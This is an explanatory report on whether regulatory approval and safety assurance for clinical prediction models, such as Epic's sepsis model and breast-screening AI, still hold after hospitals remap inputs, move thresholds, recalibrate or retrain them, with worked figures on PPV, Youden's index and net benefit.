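# Whether safety assurance survives local recalibration of centrally approved models

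## What does an approval cover, and what do sites change afterwards?

Many organisations run predictive models that someone else built. A hospital might buy software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, or a firm might license a language model to answer customers. A regulator, vendor or head office has usually assessed one version of the model beforehand. The site (the hospital, health system or firm using the model) then adapts it to its own records, staff and patients, and may change a single number or refit the whole model. Regulators and statisticians have only partly settled how much of the original assessment still applies after these changes, and when the model must be assessed again.

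An approval is an official decision to allow a product on the market. Assurance is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A hospital that changes one of the system's settings may invalidate part of that argument while the approval formally remains in force.

### The terms of an approval

Under its rule on safety and effectiveness, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2012) assesses a medical device's safety only for the people its maker intends it for and the conditions of use, including those on the label. It finds a device safe when the probable benefits of those uses, given adequate directions and warnings, outweigh the probable risks. Depending on the route, the agency approves a device, clears it as substantially equivalent to one already on the market, or grants a request to classify a new type. The FDA's *Marketing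 Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) uses "authorization" for all three.

An approval can be limited to a narrow use and a single version of a model. The FDA (2024) authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore for patients in an emergency department or hospital whose clinicians suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. The agency's decision summary, reprinted in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, also specifies the version: a locked random forest (an average over 1,000 decision trees) with 22 named inputs, 12 of which must be present for it to give a score. Thresholds at 12.2, 30.6 and 87.2 on a 0–100 scale separate four risk categories. Prenosis did not evaluate the product in patients under 18 or validate it in intensive care or labour wards, and it is not for continuous monitoring.

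The ImmunoScore's stated performance, an AUROC of 0.81 against a goal of 0.75, comes from tests at three hospitals. (AUROC measures how well scores rank patients with the condition above patients without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The summary describes the test data as independent of the tuning sites, but two of the three hospitals had also supplied 180 of the 366 patients on whom Prenosis checked the model before locking it. Only the third hospital, in Boston, played no part in building the model. The FDA's later guidance asks for test data that generally come from sites other than those used for training and tuning. So even before a buyer changes anything, there is less evidence of how the model performs at a new site than a test at three hospitals would suggest.

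### The argument behind it

Safety engineers write assurance down as a structured argument. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) quotes a standard definition that requires the argument to show that a system will operate as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". The argument has a claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the step between them as a rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim they are investigating. The international standard quoted in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) also requires the assumptions to be explicit. An assumption that needs justifying becomes a separate claim, a "side-claim" in the notation of *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in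 System Assurance* (2021).

In an invented example, a company trains a sepsis alert at three hospitals and tests it at four others. The alert gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant as a percentage risk, and fires at 30. The regulator clears it for adults on general wards, and another hospital buys it.

This hospital's patients need the alert to be acceptably safe there, but the evidence comes from a test somewhere else. That test supports the safety claim only if several conditions hold. The inputs must mean the same thing at this hospital as they did in the test. The alert must fire at the score the company tested, and a given score must correspond to the same risk. The parameters (the numbers inside the model that training sets) must be the tested ones. Staff must use the alert to predict the same outcome, for the same purpose, in similar patients. Central testing cannot establish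 most of these conditions because they are facts about the hospital.

### What the performance figures mean

The FDA (2026) cleared a sepsis alert from the company Bayesian Health after a study of 7,732 hospital stays at four hospitals. The agency reports how many septic stays the device flagged and how many non-septic stays it did not flag. Subtracting these from the total septic and non-septic stays gives the missed cases and the false alarms, which completes the counts needed for the basic measures. A septic stay counts as flagged only if a flag came within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis.

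| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 185 | 784 | 969 |
| Not flagged | 48 | 6,715 | 6,763 |
| Total | 233 | 7,499 | 7,732 |

Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the device flags, is 79.4% (185 of 233). Specificity, the share of non-cases that it does not flag, is 89.5% (6,715 of 7,499). Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, is 19.1% when counted by stay (185 of 969). The FDA reports a lower PPV, 11.7%, because it counts individual flags, and one patient may set off several. Of 1,895 flags, 221 fell in the right window.

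PPV depends on how common the condition is. About 3% of the stays in this study involved sepsis. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, which they often do not, the PPV by stay would be about 15% at a hospital where 2.2% of stays involve sepsis and about 37% at one where 7.1% do. Those are the lowest and highest rates that Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found across four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A nurse at the first hospital would see far more false alarms per real case than a nurse at the second, even with the same software and settings.

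The Bayesian Health study also had a performance target, which the device missed. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, but the interval for sensitivity was 74.2% to 84.6%. The FDA cleared the device on its overall performance. That may well have been reasonable, but it means the original safety case left no margin for a site to reduce sensitivity.

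Discrimination and calibration are properties of a model's scores, so a table of flags cannot show them. Discrimination is how well the scores rank cases above non-cases. AUROC measures it as the chance that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% develop the condition. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every score, for example, leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged but halves every predicted risk.

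### Five local changes, from shallow to deep

**Mapping the data.** Every site has to make this change before the first alert. At the invented hospital, someone has to identify which field in the records holds "lactate" and whether the laboratory reports it in millimoles per litre or in milligrams per decilitre, which gives a number nine times as large. They also have to decide what counts as the time of arrival and what happens when a test result is missing. The model's code stays the same, but the premise that its inputs mean what they meant in the test may no longer hold.

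Small differences in measurement can greatly affect a model's performance. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture images matched on patient characteristics and on hospital details such as the scanner and the priority of the order, the AUROC fell to 0.52, barely above chance. Much of the model's apparent accuracy had come from how hospitals took the X-rays. Van Calster and colleagues also warn that better measurements at a new site, made under a stricter protocol, can make a model's predictions worse.

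The ImmunoScore has a built-in gap of this kind. Two of its required inputs, procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, are blood markers that the study hospitals did not routinely measure, so a reference laboratory measured them in frozen samples. A hospital using the product has to run those tests itself, quickly and on fresh blood.

**Moving the threshold.** After a month the nurses complain of false alarms, and the hospital's sepsis committee raises the threshold from 30 to 40. Every patient keeps the same score, so discrimination and calibration do not change. Sensitivity falls or stays the same, and specificity rises or stays the same. The stated values of both were for the threshold of 30, which the hospital no longer uses.

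A site that keeps the vendor's threshold may still not get the vendor's sensitivity. Wong and colleagues studied the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial product, at four health systems that had each refitted it to their own data. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another. A threshold may also depend on how doctors at particular hospitals treat patients. Prenosis set the boundary between the ImmunoScore's low and medium categories to allow a 50% false-positive rate, because that roughly matched how often doctors at several hospitals gave early antibiotics to patients who turned out not to have sepsis. That reason does not apply at a hospital that prescribes more sparingly, even if it keeps the same boundary.

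**Recalibrating the scores.** Six months in, an analyst notices that only 10% of patients with a score of 20 develop sepsis. She fits a correction that lowers all the scores to match local frequencies. The model still uses its inputs in the same way and ranks patients in the same order. But a given score no longer stands for the risk it stood for in the test, so thresholds and anything else tied to the scores no longer mean what they did. If she halves the scores and nobody changes the alert threshold of 40, only patients who used to score 80 or more will set off the alert, which greatly reduces its sensitivity.

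Next the vendor offers to retrain the model's parameters on three years of the hospital's own records. A fast heart rate may now count for more and a raised white-cell count for less, so patients change places in the ranking. The hospital would no longer be running the model the company tested, and the old sensitivity, AUROC and subgroup results would describe a different mathematical function. Those results are still some evidence about the retraining method, since a method that worked at several hospitals is more likely to work at the next, but that argument needs its own evidence.

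**Changing the outcome or the use.** Finally, the hospital switches the alert on in the labour ward, starts using the score to decide who gets an intensive-care bed, or retrains the model to predict a billing code for sepsis instead of a doctor's diagnosis. In the first two cases the software need not change, but the top claim has changed, and the old evidence does not address the new claim. Uses of "sepsis prediction" can differ widely, as they do between the two FDA-authorised products. In the ImmunoScore's test population, where doctors already suspected infection, physicians judged more than a fifth of patients septic. In Bayesian Health's population, which included all adults, about 3% were septic. A hospital that ran the ImmunoScore on everyone would move it from the first kind of population to the second.

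Depth in this ordering means how much of the original argument a change affects. It is a poor guide to harm, because a careful retraining may improve care, while a wrongly entered laboratory unit can ruin an alert whose code is unchanged. Some changes also have to be made together, since a retrained model produces new scores and so needs a new threshold. The FDA calls changes that differ between clinical sites "local adaptations", and a manufacturer can seek authorisation for some of them in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

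### The dilemma

A site that makes the deeper changes ends up with a model that nobody outside the site has tested. Forbidding local changes would prevent this, but the authorised version would work everywhere only if the premises of its approval held everywhere. Van Calster and colleagues give three reasons to expect that they do not: patients differ between places, measurements differ between places, and both drift over time.

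EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, overestimated the risk in Great Britain and Ireland in 2001, when it predicted 5.6% mortality on average and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no systematic decline over 317,292 operations, so anyone who monitored only that would have missed the problem. A model for deaths from COVID-19 did even worse when researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Based on the spread of results, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths in a new group could plausibly fall anywhere between 0.23 and 1.89, so a hospital that adopted the model unchanged might have seen about a quarter of the predicted deaths or almost twice as many.

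*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, from a series in the medical journal *BMJ*, warns that people may wrongly take the word "validated" as a sign that a model is approved for clinical use, when many models that have been through some form of validation still perform poorly. The FDA partly addresses this problem for sepsis software by requiring the manufacturer to monitor performance in real use and look for the sources of any difference from the validation study.

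Van Calster and colleagues recommend local validation, a test on the site's own data, before a hospital starts using a model, and updating the model where calibration is poor. This would ease the dilemma by providing evidence about both the version in use and the place where it is used. They cite a rule of thumb that the test needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. Where 3% of stays involve sepsis, that means roughly 3,300 to 6,700 stays with reliable diagnoses, and records used for retraining cannot also be used for the test. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them locally. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first Epic Sepsis Model, which several outside teams then found ranked patients poorly and misstated their risks.

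## How well did the first Epic Sepsis Model work at other hospitals?

Epic Systems sells electronic health records software that, according to its chief executive, serves 54% of patients in the United States, a figure repeated in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The sepsis model came as part of the software, so hospitals already using Epic could start using the model with little extra work. University of Colorado Health, for example, licensed it in 2017.

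Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input (age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, procedures) by a weight, adds the products to get a total z, and converts z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Clinicians see this as a score from 0 to 100. "Penalised" means that the training procedure favours smaller weights, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Epic fitted the weights to records from three health systems and gave every customer the same ones; *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* calls them "static coefficients". A hospital could choose its own threshold, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

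Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) takes that range from an Epic document that only people with customer access can open. This assurance came from the vendor, and version 1 appears to have reached hospitals without FDA authorisation. The FDA created a device category for software that predicts or diagnoses sepsis only in 2024, when it authorised the ImmunoScore. Researchers who tested Epic's model in 2021 attributed its spread among hospitals to easy integration and "loose federal regulations", according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

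### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

Those researchers worked at the University of Michigan, whose hospital had played no part in building the model. They used the scores the model had calculated every 15 minutes for 27,697 adults, over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as septic if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction, all within six hours. About 7% of stays qualified. The researchers counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis towards the result.

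The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's suggested range, it raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Sepsis developed in 843 of those stays, a PPV of 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 septic stays, so its sensitivity was 33%. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, staff who responded only to a patient's first alert would still have to assess eight patients to find one case.

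The team also checked how often the model's alerts would have given clinicians new information. The model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics and whose treatment an alert might have sped up. That is about one such patient for every 38 flagged stays.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the Michigan set-up hypothetical and said the researchers had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It said their threshold suited a rapid-response team that wants to catch more possible cases, and that a higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also counted the 183 patients in the model's favour, saying clinicians might otherwise have missed them.

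The argument about the threshold is only partly right. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it could not have changed the AUROC or caught any of the two-thirds of sepsis cases that the model missed. The point about tuning matters more for assurance, because if the model needs local work before it performs as described, the vendor's figures never applied to the product as delivered.

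Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan authors, gave a different explanation for the gap and said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," he told the university. Epic had counted patients as septic if hospitals billed for sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected that billing habits differ between hospitals and that clinicians miss cases. On this account, Epic's model predicted when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

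The model's measured accuracy can depend a good deal on how sepsis is defined. An earlier study, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), tested the model on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals. The researchers, one of whom worked for Epic, identified sepsis by billing codes, as Epic did. They found an AUROC of 0.73 and, at a threshold of 5, a sensitivity of 66% and a PPV of 44%. The hospitals' existing warning score had a lower AUROC, 0.62.

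The PPV was higher in Colorado, at 44%, than in Michigan mostly because sepsis was more common. By billing code, 18% of the Colorado stays involved sepsis, compared with 7% in Michigan. Bennett and colleagues' figures imply a specificity of about 81%, close to Michigan's 83%. If sepsis had been as rare in Colorado as in Michigan, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the PPV would have been about 20%. Some of the extra sepsis may have been real, since the Colorado team studied 15 selected units, including four intensive care units, and some may have been due to coding. Sepsis has no definitive test, so neither definition can be shown to be the correct one, but a hospital that wants to treat patients sooner needs to know how well the model detects sepsis before clinicians act. In Colorado, the score typically reached the threshold seven hours after the first blood test for lactate, which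 doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

### One set of weights at nine hospitals

The Michigan result could have been specific to Michigan. A later study compared nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions.

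Patel and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital from the study's authors:

| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |

Hospitals A and B account for most of the link between the model's performance and sepsis rates. The link is weak among the other seven. Hospital E had twice the sepsis rate of Hospital C but nearly the same AUROC, and the model did badly at Hospital H, where the sepsis rate was middling. So a hospital could not have predicted how well the model would work there from its sepsis rate alone. The data also come from the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed who was in hospital and may have changed the results.

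Patel and colleagues pooled these nine results with two from Michigan and got an average AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). All eleven results fall below 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. Nine of them come from a single network and the two Michigan samples overlap, so the evidence is narrower than the count suggests. Still, the spread is hard to explain by chance in samples this large. By the usual statistical measure, 99.7% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies and sites. The model ranked patients little better than chance at Hospital A but came close to Epic's figures at Hospital C, so the average is a poor guide for any one hospital.

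### Alerts that come too late

A correct alert can still be useless if the doctor has already started treatment. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied the alert's timing at two county emergency departments in Houston, where it was live throughout 2023 at a threshold of 6. They examined 145,885 visits and applied the international Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a marked worsening in an organ failure score, to patients for whom clinicians had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics.

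Over the whole hospital visit, the model flagged 41.5% of septic patients, and 31% of its alerts were correct. When the team counted only alerts followed by sepsis within six hours, the sensitivity was 14.7% and the PPV was 7.6%. The 14.7% figure overstates sensitivity because it leaves out 1,703 septic patients whose alerts fell outside that window, counting those alerts as false alarms instead of missed cases. Of all septic patients, 10% had a timely alert. In half the septic visits with an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

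Because the alert was live, it may have affected what the team was measuring. It could have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that counted towards the definition of sepsis, making the model look better. It could also have led to early treatment that prevented organ failure, making a correct alert look like a false alarm. Ostermayer and colleagues suspect that Houston's mostly Hispanic and Black patients differed from the patients Epic used to build the model, but they did not test whether accuracy varied by race.

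In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether the model identified sepsis before doctors suspected it. They again used data from Michigan, this time a larger sample of 77,582 stays from 2018 to 2020. They evaluated the model three times on the same patients, using each patient's highest score up to a cut-off that they moved earlier each time. The earliest cut-off was the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

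| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of septic stays, a clinician had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, so the model's good result in the first row came mostly from scores it produced after clinicians had already started to act.

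### Was the model copying the doctors?

Jenna Wiens, the study's senior author, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain traces of the answer. Epic's model uses drugs as inputs, and Kamran and colleagues suggest that antibiotics in particular may be the source of the leakage. If Epic dated sepsis to when a clinician intervened, training would reward a model for raising its score as soon as the antibiotic order appeared. That model would do well in a retrospective test but give the doctor who wrote the order no new information.

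Leakage might also help explain why results varied between hospitals, although nobody has tested this. An antibiotic order is strong evidence of suspected sepsis on a ward where doctors seldom prescribe antibiotics. The same order is much weaker evidence on a cancer ward, where many patients receive antibiotics as a precaution, but the model gives it the same weight.

The Michigan data support leakage in general better than the theory about antibiotics. When Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before a given order, accuracy was lower for diagnostic orders than for treatment orders. The AUROC was 0.53 before the blood culture order, 0.49 before the first diagnostic order (culture or lactate), and 0.55 before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids). Diagnostic orders also tend to come earlier, when the model has less data. The median septic patient had 22 laboratory and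 drug orders on record at the first sign of suspicion and 79 on meeting the sepsis criteria.

To separate the two effects, the team built a simple comparison model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no data on what clinicians had ordered. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first order. The AUROC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Lack of data therefore probably explains much of Epic's drop, and reliance on clinicians' behaviour some of the rest. The comparison model's result also suggests that predicting sepsis before a doctor suspects it is very hard for any model.

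The AUROC of 0.47 probably makes the model look worse than it was. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, and patients whom doctors suspected of sepsis within hours of arrival had little time to reach a high one, while patients without sepsis may have had days. That could push the AUROC below 0.5 even if the model predicted sepsis slightly better than chance.

### A model that travelled better

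Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University in North Carolina, kept its accuracy when researchers tested it at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The model is a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's measurements in sequence, and Duke trained it on hospital records from 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports the Ohio test. Their preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, covers 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in 2020 and 2021. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. The preprint gives Duke's original figure as 0.88 in one place and 0.83 in another, both lower than the Ohio results.

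Valan and colleagues describe no retraining or recalibration, so they seem to have used the model's original weights. In their analysis, they set a separate threshold for each department so that 20% of alerts would be correct. At those thresholds, the model caught 76% and 71% of cases at the two departments attached to hospitals, but 61% and 27% at the two standalone departments. The department where it caught 27% also had the highest AUROC, 0.960. Sepsis was probably rarer there, which makes it harder to get 20% of alerts correct.

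This is encouraging evidence, but it does not show that Sepsis Watch is the better model. Its own developers tested it on past records, using a definition of sepsis they had developed earlier, whereas the Michigan team judged Epic's model by a definition Epic had not used. Emergency departments also see many people with minor complaints, whom any model can easily rank below a septic patient, and this raises the AUROC. Valan and colleagues counted scores up to when a patient met the sepsis criteria, one of which was a blood culture order. Sepsis Watch takes drugs as inputs too, so it might also lose accuracy if someone discarded every score from after the first order, as Kamran and colleagues did. The average warning of about four to five hours has the same weakness, because it is measured to when the patient met the criteria, not to when a doctor first suspected sepsis.

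The hospitals in the studies of version 1 used the weights Epic supplied, without the local refitting introduced with version 2 in November 2022. The model's accuracy was still lower than Epic reported and varied widely between hospitals, so results from a central test can fail to hold at other hospitals even when nobody changes the model.

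## What changes when a site moves the alert threshold?

When researchers criticised the first version of Epic's sepsis model, the company replied that a higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. A hospital can raise the threshold by entering a new number, without changing the model's scores or AUROC.

The AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. A hospital that sets a threshold picks one point on that curve, and the area is the same whichever point it picks. The approved sensitivity and specificity apply only to the approved threshold, so they no longer describe the alert once the hospital changes that threshold.

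*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* gives an example in which only the threshold differs. At the developer's recommended threshold of 10, an AI system caught 282 of 318 cancers (88.7%). At a threshold of 4.5, where its specificity matched that of human readers, it caught 293 (92.1%) but also raised more false alarms.

### From error rates to alerts

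Staff see alerts, so the figure that matters most to them is the PPV. If P is the share of patients who have the condition, then:

PPV = (sensitivity × P) / [sensitivity × P + (1 − specificity) × (1 − P)]

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of all patients who get a correct alert divided by the share who get any alert, correct or false. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.83 for the second version of Epic's model, and 4.1% of the patients developed sepsis. Correct alerts therefore make up 0.60 × 0.041 = 0.0246 of patients and false alerts 0.17 × 0.959 = 0.163, so the PPV is 0.0246/0.1876, or about 13%.

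In the same study, 1.8% of patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland developed sepsis. If sensitivity and specificity there had matched Michigan's, the PPV would have been about 6%.

| Per 1,000 patients | 4.1% have sepsis | 1.8% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 25 | 11 |
| Missed cases | 16 | 7 |
| False alerts | 163 | 167 |
| PPV | 13% | 6% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes, because almost no one in either column has sepsis. The number of true alerts falls by more than half, so staff would see about 15 false alerts for each true one, up from about seven.

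MetroHealth's actual PPV was 20%, because its retrained version of the model, at the site's own threshold, had a specificity of 0.96. A false-positive rate of 4% instead of 17% means 39 false alerts per 1,000 patients instead of 167. When a condition is rare, a small gain in specificity removes many false alarms. This makes raising the threshold tempting, but it also means more missed cases, and it is harder to decide how many of those a hospital should accept.

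### Choosing a threshold

Some sites choose a sensitivity first and then set the threshold to reach it. Wong and colleagues did this to compare four health systems, setting each threshold to catch 60% of cases, and a hospital does the same when it insists on catching "at least 90%". In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) object that such a target has no basis in decision theory, however reasonable it sounds, because the threshold that meets it depends on how common the condition is and how well the model works locally. The target also puts no limit on false alarms, so a committee that adopts it accepts however many its own patients produce. In the sepsis study, a sensitivity of 60% came with about seven false alerts per true one in Michigan and about three at Oregon Health & Science University.

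Others base the threshold on the number of alerts that staff can handle. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, did this for Google's mammography AI in London. In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and many services send disagreements to further readers for arbitration. They aimed to keep the share of women the AI would recall for more tests within two percentage points of the first human reader's, and the predicted number of arbitrations below 2.5 times the usual level. This is practical, since an alert is no help if nobody has time to answer it. But it makes the acceptable number of missed cancers depend on staffing, so a service that lost a radiologist would have to tolerate more missed cancers.

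A popular statistical rule picks the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index gives one percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as one of specificity, but the two points represent very different numbers of people. Among 1,000 patients of whom 41 have sepsis, a point of sensitivity is 0.41 of a patient and a point of specificity is 9.59 patients. The rule therefore gives one missed case the same weight as about 23 false alarms. At a hospital where 18 in 1,000 patients have sepsis, it gives one missed case the same weight as about 55.

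Smits (2010) showed in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that Youden's J gives errors in sick patients a relative weight of 1 − P, where P is the disease's prevalence, so the weight changes with the population. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who judges a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men. But Smits says Youden's J may still suit some screening programmes where a positive result leads only to a doctor's appointment, so false alarms have minor consequences.

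The same thing can happen inside one health system. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that when Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts tested its locally trained version of Epic's model, the Youden threshold was 9 for all hospital visits and 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About 3% of the first group and 10% of the second had sepsis. At those rates, the Youden rule treats one missed case as equal to 33 false alarms across all visits but only nine among emergency admissions, a difference unlikely to match the judgment of any doctor there.

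### Net benefit

Van Calster and colleagues recommend starting from the medical judgement instead. Suppose that acting on an alert does a patient with sepsis an amount of good B and a patient without it an amount of harm H. For a patient whose risk is t, acting is only just worthwhile when the expected good equals the expected harm, so t × B = (1 − t) × H. Rearranging gives H/B = t/(1 − t). *The continuous net benefit* (2024) states the same relation in terms of the value of each right and wrong decision. Anyone who chooses a risk threshold has therefore also put a price on a false alarm, and net benefit uses that price to combine both kinds of result in one number:

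Net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × t/(1 − t)

Setting the alert threshold at 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true case. When researchers asked clinicians in several countries about surgery for ovarian tumours, the thresholds they considered reasonable ranged from 5% to 40%, or from 19 false alarms per true case down to 1.5. Because expert opinion varies this much, a single threshold for every hospital is hard to defend.

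In the sepsis example, the alert's value depends heavily on the weight given to false alarms. For a hospital that would accept nine false alarms per true alert, the Michigan figures give 24.6 − 163/9 = 6.5 per 1,000 patients, which is equivalent to finding 6.5 cases with no false alarms. With the same error rates but 1.8% of patients septic, the result is 10.8 − 167/9, or about −7.7. Switching the alert off would score zero, so this hospital would be better off without it. If its doctors would accept 19 false alarms per true alert, the result would be +2.0, and the alert would be worth keeping.

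A hospital that uses net benefit to choose a threshold still needs local data. If it accepts nine false alarms per case, it should act at a true risk of 10%, which is a score of 10 only if the model is well calibrated. ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, underestimated risk in the data that Van Calster and colleagues used, where 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. When a missed cancer was counted as nine times as harmful as an unnecessary operation, the cut-off that minimised total harm was a score of 6%. The Mass General Brigham team also warns that a score of 60 from its sepsis model does not mean a 60% risk. That team found a net benefit only at low threshold probabilities, so the model helps only hospitals that consider a false alarm much less harmful than a missed case.

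Net benefit has an advantage over the other methods because it requires the hospital to state how it weighs a missed case against a false alert. A fixed sensitivity, an alert budget and Youden's index also imply a weighting, but a committee can adopt any of them without noticing what it is.

### The X-ray upgrade in Scotland

A threshold can also become wrong without anyone changing it. The breast screening service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, recalled 5.0% of women for further tests between 2016 and 2019. Researchers later ran Mia, a commercial AI product approved for sale in Europe, on 55,916 of those screens. At the vendor's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women. Its AUROC was 0.95, so it ranked the mammograms well. But the vendor had not evaluated Mia on this model of X-ray machine, and the threshold was far too low for that machine's images.

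The vendor used local data to set a new threshold of 0.2938. The researchers then noticed that Mia's recall rate had jumped on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. Image metadata showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software. Nobody had altered the AI, but its monthly recall rate was 8% to 13% on the old machine software and 24% to 39% on the new. The first human reader's rate stayed between about 3% and 8% throughout.

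The vendor then set two thresholds, 0.2712 for images from before the upgrade and 0.4319 for those after it. The researchers compared them with the original threshold on 45,444 screens:

| | Original threshold | New thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 48.3% | 13.0% |
| Cancers flagged, of 303 | 298 | 277 |
| False alarms | 21,631 | 5,619 |

The change avoided 16,012 false alarms but missed 21 more cancers, about one for every 760 women spared a recall. Most people would probably accept that trade, since a programme that recalled half of all women could not function. But choosing a threshold still means deciding how many cancers to miss, and here the vendor proposed the numbers. The vendor also needed a set of 16,204 local screens, and there were so few cancers after the upgrade that the researchers had to supply 35 more.

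### Newer evidence from breast screening

Kelly and colleagues planned from the start to set a separate threshold for each screening service. They chose each threshold using the service's older data and left the model's weights unchanged. In late 2023 and early 2024, they ran the AI at two London services without letting its results affect any woman's care. Within about two weeks, it was clear that the thresholds were too low. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

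After the team raised both thresholds, the AI's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, which met the target of staying within two percentage points of the human reader, and to 10% at the second, which did not. The AUROC was 0.98 in both the earlier data and live use, so, as with EuroSCORE, it did not reveal the problem. Kelly and colleagues attribute the problem to changes in the machines, the patients and the habits of human readers over the eight years between the two datasets. One of the newer machines was the model used in Grampian. In the team's older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women screened on that model and 6.3% on its predecessor, so two companies' products had trouble with the same equipment.

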